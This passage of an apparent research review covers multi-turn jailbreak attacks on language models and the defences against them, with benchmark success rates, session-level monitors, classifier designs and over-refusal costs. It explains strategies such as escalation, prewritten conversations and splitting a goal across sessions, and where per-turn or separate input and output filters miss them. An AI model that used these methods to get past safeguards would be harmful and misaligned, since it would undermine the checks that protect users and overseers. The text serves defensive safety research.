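| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The paper reports that steady escalation did best on every model, but it tied with mild questions on the two Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. On five of the seven models, escalation's lead over mild questions was at most ten percentage points, or five requests. The strongest evidence that order matters comes from Llama-3, where escalation led by at least 34 points. On Gemma-2-9B, escalation beat mild questions by 24 points but random order by only six.

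Mild preparation therefore worked almost as well as escalation on most of these models. It may have helped just by surrounding the final request with related, harmless material, which an attacker can also do in a single prompt. On the Vicuna models, random order did far worse than the other two, perhaps because an openly harmful question came early and led to a refusal that affected the rest of the conversation. The experiment doesn't test that explanation.

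### Conversations written in advance

Conversations written in advance can jailbreak fairly recent models, even though the messages don't adapt to the target's replies. *MultiBreak*, the benchmark from May 2026, contains 10,389 such conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 different harmful aims. Three attacker models wrote most of them. The researchers tried each batch on several target models, kept the conversations that succeeded often enough, and trained the attacker models on them before generating more.

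They then measured how often the conversations succeeded within one, five and ten tries. The table gives the rates for one and ten tries, according to two judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini.

| Target | Llama Guard, one try | Llama Guard, ten tries | GPT-4o-mini, one try | GPT-4o-mini, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 88.4% | 80.4% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 89.0% | 69.6% | 88.5% |
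| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 93.8% | 63.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 95.4% | 48.0% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 96.8% | 26.6% | 77.9% |

Both commercial models are small, inexpensive versions from 2025, so these results don't show how well the companies' strongest models would resist. They do measure how much repetition adds when the messages stay the same. As scored by GPT-4o-mini, the success rate on the DeepSeek model rose from 26.6% with one try to 77.9% with ten. If each try had an independent 26.6% chance of success, ten tries would have reached 95%. On GPT-4.1-mini, most of the conversations worked the first time, and nine more tries added only 13 percentage points.

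The judges disagreed most about the two models at the bottom of the table. In a sample checked by humans, people agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of the DeepSeek model's replies and with the GPT judge on only 13%, mostly because the GPT judge missed answers that people considered harmful. For GPT-4.1-mini, people agreed with the GPT judge 91% of the time and with Llama Guard 79% of the time, so the better judge depends on the model being tested. On CoSafe, an older set of conversations, the two judges put the success rate against GPT-4.1-mini at 1.9% and 55.2%.

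Selection also affects *MultiBreak*'s comparison of multi-turn conversations with single prompts. The conversations had already passed a test of whether they could jailbreak several models, but the paper describes no such selection for the single prompts.

The high success rates of these prewritten conversations seem to conflict with the results of MT-JailBench, where the two attacks that write each message in response to the target did best. Selection may explain the difference. In MT-JailBench, each attack had only a few plans per request and had to use them even if they were bad, whereas *MultiBreak* discarded conversations that failed. GPTFuzzer similarly searches for single prompts that work and then reuses them. Searching more beforehand may therefore let an attacker adapt less during the conversation.

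The studies agree more closely that dividing a fixed text into several messages made little difference on average in either direction. The larger differences came from what the messages contained, how the attacker responded to refusals and how many attempts it had, all of which an attacker can vary without a conversation. None of the comparisons above meets all the requirements for measuring what the conversation itself adds. Researchers would need to give the same attacker model the same number of messages, once in a continuing conversation and once as separate prompts, let it learn from every reply in both cases, and have people grade a sample of the results.

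## Defences that judge the whole conversation

A chat model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, but the safeguards around it may check much less. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three scopes of observation: a single turn, a session (one whole conversation), and several linked sessions.

Suppose the newspaper picks each day's word from a list of 2,000, and a player asks the puzzle assistant yes-or-no questions about tomorrow's word, such as whether it is an animal or has more than five letters. A filter that checks one turn at a time allows each answer because each is an ordinary hint. But a well-chosen question halves the number of possible words, so eleven answers are enough to leave only one. A filter that reads the whole conversation can add up the hints and stop the assistant after the fifth. If the player then asks the other six questions in a new conversation,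 neither conversation alone narrows the list to fewer than about 30 words. Only a filter that links the two could detect that the player has the answer.

A nested prompt contains everything in one message, so a filter that checks single turns can catch it if it recognises the request. Detecting attacks that escalate over a conversation usually requires checking the whole session, and detecting attacks that split the goal across sessions requires checking those sessions together. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues base these conclusions on an analysis of how the attacks work and did not test any monitors.

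They call checks on single turns "structurally insufficient", which is too strong for some attacks. A Crescendo conversation often ends with one reply that contains the prohibited material, and an output filter can catch that reply without checking the earlier turns. Google's filter did so twice in the tests by Russinovich and colleagues. The word-guessing player is harder to stop because no reply contains the word.

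A session-level monitor can update its risk estimate after every turn and alert a reviewer during the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues recommend testing how early such a monitor raises the alarm and how stable its decisions are, as well as whether it is eventually right.

### Reminders and safety training

The simplest defence is to remind the model in the prompt to behave responsibly. This almost stopped DeepInception on GPT-4 and GPT-4o but did little on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

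In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences against single-message attacks. Four of these alter the user's message before the model receives it, for example by adding safety instructions. Used alone, these four reduced attack success by 2% to 18%, and the best combination of them reduced it by 30.5%. Luo and Han used Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the two models on which the DeepInception reminder had failed, so newer models might benefit more.

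Safety training now largely stops persona attacks, the oldest family. When Luo and Han tried DAN and two other well-known personas on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, none succeeded on more than 1% of 100 requests, while the same requests without a persona succeeded 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Two attacks that nest the request inside another task succeeded much more often, though they had larger query budgets. ReNeLLM succeeded on 87% of requests with GPT-4o and 12% with Claude Sonnet 4, and SequentialBreak on 98% and 60%.

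Training against multi-turn attacks requires example conversations. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 1,680 conversations to train three small open models in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning, with refusals as the example answers, and direct preference optimisation. In the latter, the model trains on pairs of replies, one harmful and one a refusal, and learns to favour the refusal.

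Both made multi-turn attacks much less successful, but the models also refused more harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 58.5% to 19.5% but raised refusals on one set of harmless prompts from 14% to 57%. Fine-tuning also made all three models worse at programming. Lu and colleagues point out that a low attack success rate means little if a model achieves it by refusing indiscriminately.

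### Changing the model's internal states

Lu and colleagues looked for the cause of these refusals in the models' representations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how a drug damages the body, had representations close to those of harmful questions. Training that disrupted the harmful representations therefore disrupted some harmless ones too.

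Their method, X-Boundary, trains the model to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

L = cₑLₑ + cₛLₛ + cᵣLᵣ

The erasing term, Lₑ, is large when the model's representation of a harmful question and answer still points in the same direction as it did before training. Minimising it turns the representation until it is at right angles to the original, so the model can no longer use it as before. The separating term, Lₛ, similarly pushes the representations of harmless questions on sensitive subjects away from those of refusals. It uses refusals because the rest of the training tends to move harmful representations towards them. The retaining term, Lᵣ, penalises changes to the representations of harmless material and existing refusals. The erasing and separating terms have more weight early in training, and the retaining term has more weight later.

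The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B. Circuit breaking is an earlier method that also redirects harmful representations but has no separating term. The last two columns show the share of harmless prompts in two test sets that the model refused.

| Training | ActorAttack succeeds | Crescendo succeeds | Refusals, OR-Bench | Refusals, PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.5% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
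| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 8.0% | 22.0% | 57.3% |
| Preference optimisation | 17.5% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 41.0% |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

X-Boundary stopped as many attacks as circuit breaking and refused far fewer harmless prompts, although it still doubled the refusal rate on PHTest. The ActorAttack figures may overstate how well all the trained models resist attacks, because the training conversations came from the same paper as that attack. Crescendo is a better test of whether the protection carries over to other attacks.

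### Tracking the course of a dialogue

A defence can also leave the model unchanged and monitor where the conversation is heading. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) borrows a method from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines such as aircraft within safe limits. Its system, NBF-LLM, represents the conversation as a point that moves with every turn. A small neural network, called a barrier function, learns the border between safe and unsafe regions. Before the model answers a message, the system predicts where the message would move the point and blocks it if the point would cross the border.

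With the puzzle assistant, the point's position might represent how many words remain possible. The system would allow the first few questions and block the one that would leave too few words. A conversation that starts in the safe region and never crosses the border stays safe indefinitely, provided the network has learned the border correctly and predicts each step well. According to *TRACE* (2026), which tests NBF-LLM against a newer defence, NBF-LLM's training data came from four kinds of multi-turn attack on a single old model, GPT-3.5.

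*MultiBreak* independently tests both methods using its own prewritten conversations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the conversations succeeded on the first try 62.1% of the time with no added defence, 24.0% with NBF-LLM and 18.1% with X-Boundary. On GPT-4.1-mini, NBF-LLM reduced the success rate from 71.0% to 19.4%. X-Boundary requires changing the model itself, so outsiders can't apply it to GPT-4.1-mini.

Both defences therefore blocked well over half of the attacks that would have worked, including many unlike those in their training data. Since the conversations were fixed in advance, an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better than these figures suggest. With the defences in place, requests for help with breaking into computers went from among the most successful to among the least, while requests for risky medical, legal or financial advice remained a weak spot. *MultiBreak* doesn't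 report how many harmless conversations the defences blocked in this test.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the barrier idea to the model's internal states as the model writes. An operator can adjust the strength of the intervention during use. Stronger settings reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to zero, but also somewhat reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

### Classifiers that read both sides

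Commercial developers rely heavily on separate classifiers. Anthropic described an early version of its system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), named after a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed, which the company uses to generate artificial training examples. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output as it was generated. The rules concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence about other prohibited subjects.

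The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by the Anthropic team that developed the system's successors. Checking input and output separately also left a gap, because the meaning of a reply can depend on the question. If a player asks whether tomorrow's word is "heron" and the assistant answers "Yes", an output classifier that receives only the answer cannot detect that it gives away the solution.

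Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The resulting system needed 50% more compute than its predecessor. To reduce this, they had a smaller classifier check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because they lead to a second check, not a refusal.

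In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computed while writing its reply. In an example based on one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends around 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, according to its report *Path to Astra*.

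A probe that runs during a reply has to score the text before the reply is finished. Many harmful exchanges begin innocently, but the training label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe to treat innocent openings as suspicious. During training, Cunningham and colleagues give little weight to the points where the probe predicts no harm, so it can score the opening as harmless and still detect the harmful part later. They also average the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, which keeps one odd word from raising an alarm.

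To test each version, they offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain. A language model graded the answers to eight test questions against lists of points that a full answer would cover. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

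| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost (input and output classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

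The cost fell sharply, which is easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small and the rewards and test questions changed between some rounds. Even if the final system were only as robust as the separate classifiers, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in seven.

The results were similar for attacks that answered all eight questions. Testers found four against the separate classifiers, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Participants in the reward programme also found none against the system with a small and a large classifier, but expert testers outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools, so the results depend partly on who does the testing.

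Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attack methods to difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

### Combining defences

Luo and Han also tested input filters, changes to the prompt and output filters, separately and in combination. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the best single filter reduced attack success by 80%, and the strongest combination they recommend reduced it by 97%. These are relative reductions, so an attack that had worked on 50% of requests would still work on 10% with the single filter and 1.5% with the combination.

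They then tried three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini with new requests. Usefulness is measured by how often a judge model prefers the defended model's answers to a reference model's. Refusals are counted on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without the added defences, the model refused none of these 250 prompts.

| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness | Harmless prompts refused | Added delay (on Llama-3-8B) |
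|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a change to the prompt, three output filters | 100% | +1.4% | 7.6% | 2.16 seconds |
| Two input filters, two output filters | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two small input filters | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% | None |

The largest combination stopped every attack, and the cheapest gave most of that protection. The combination with four filters did only slightly better than the cheapest. The four-filter and largest combinations each refused more than six times as many of the harmless prompts as the cheapest. Results on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were similar, with reductions of 85% to 96%.

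CASCADE used only single-message attacks, so it can't show how these combinations would perform in a long conversation. Luo and Han also left out the most advanced commercial models because the attacks almost never succeeded on them in trial runs. This low success rate is encouraging evidence about those models' safeguards against known single-message attacks.

### The price of a wider view

The refusal rates above vary widely, partly because the tests differ. Luo and Han used prompts chosen to be confusing, whereas Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of all real traffic and includes any harmful requests that the system correctly refused. Even at that low rate, a service that received 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them. Refusals also mostly affect people who work near a prohibited subject. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically"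 broad range of biology questions caused Fable 5 to hand the conversation to an older model.

Delays matter more when a model works as an agent, planning and using tools over many steps. Mia and colleagues note that a defence may then run again at every step. They also found that a filter can block an unsafe final reply after the agent has already acted unsafely. A monitor may therefore need the agent's plans, stored memories and tool calls as well as the full conversation transcript.

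To link sessions, a company must store conversations and know which ones belong together. Mowshowitz reports that Fable users must allow Anthropic to retain their data for 30 days. OpenAI says that its safeguards have become better at using context from other conversations, and that it applies extra measures to accounts it considers higher risk. If such a system flags someone by mistake, the error can affect all of that person's later conversations. A determined attacker could still divide the work between accounts or companies, which no single company could easily link.

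### Where the leading models stand

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, including in long interactions. The company bases this on its own tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. Before any classifier intervened, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, or all but about one in twelve.

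Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less serious ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those on Opus 5, which has less restrictive safeguards. Both companies have since released newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and results for one version don't necessarily apply to the next.

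Developers and outsiders sometimes disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Government testers could help settle such disputes. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for attacking versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but the robustness figures in their paper come from Anthropic's own reward programme.
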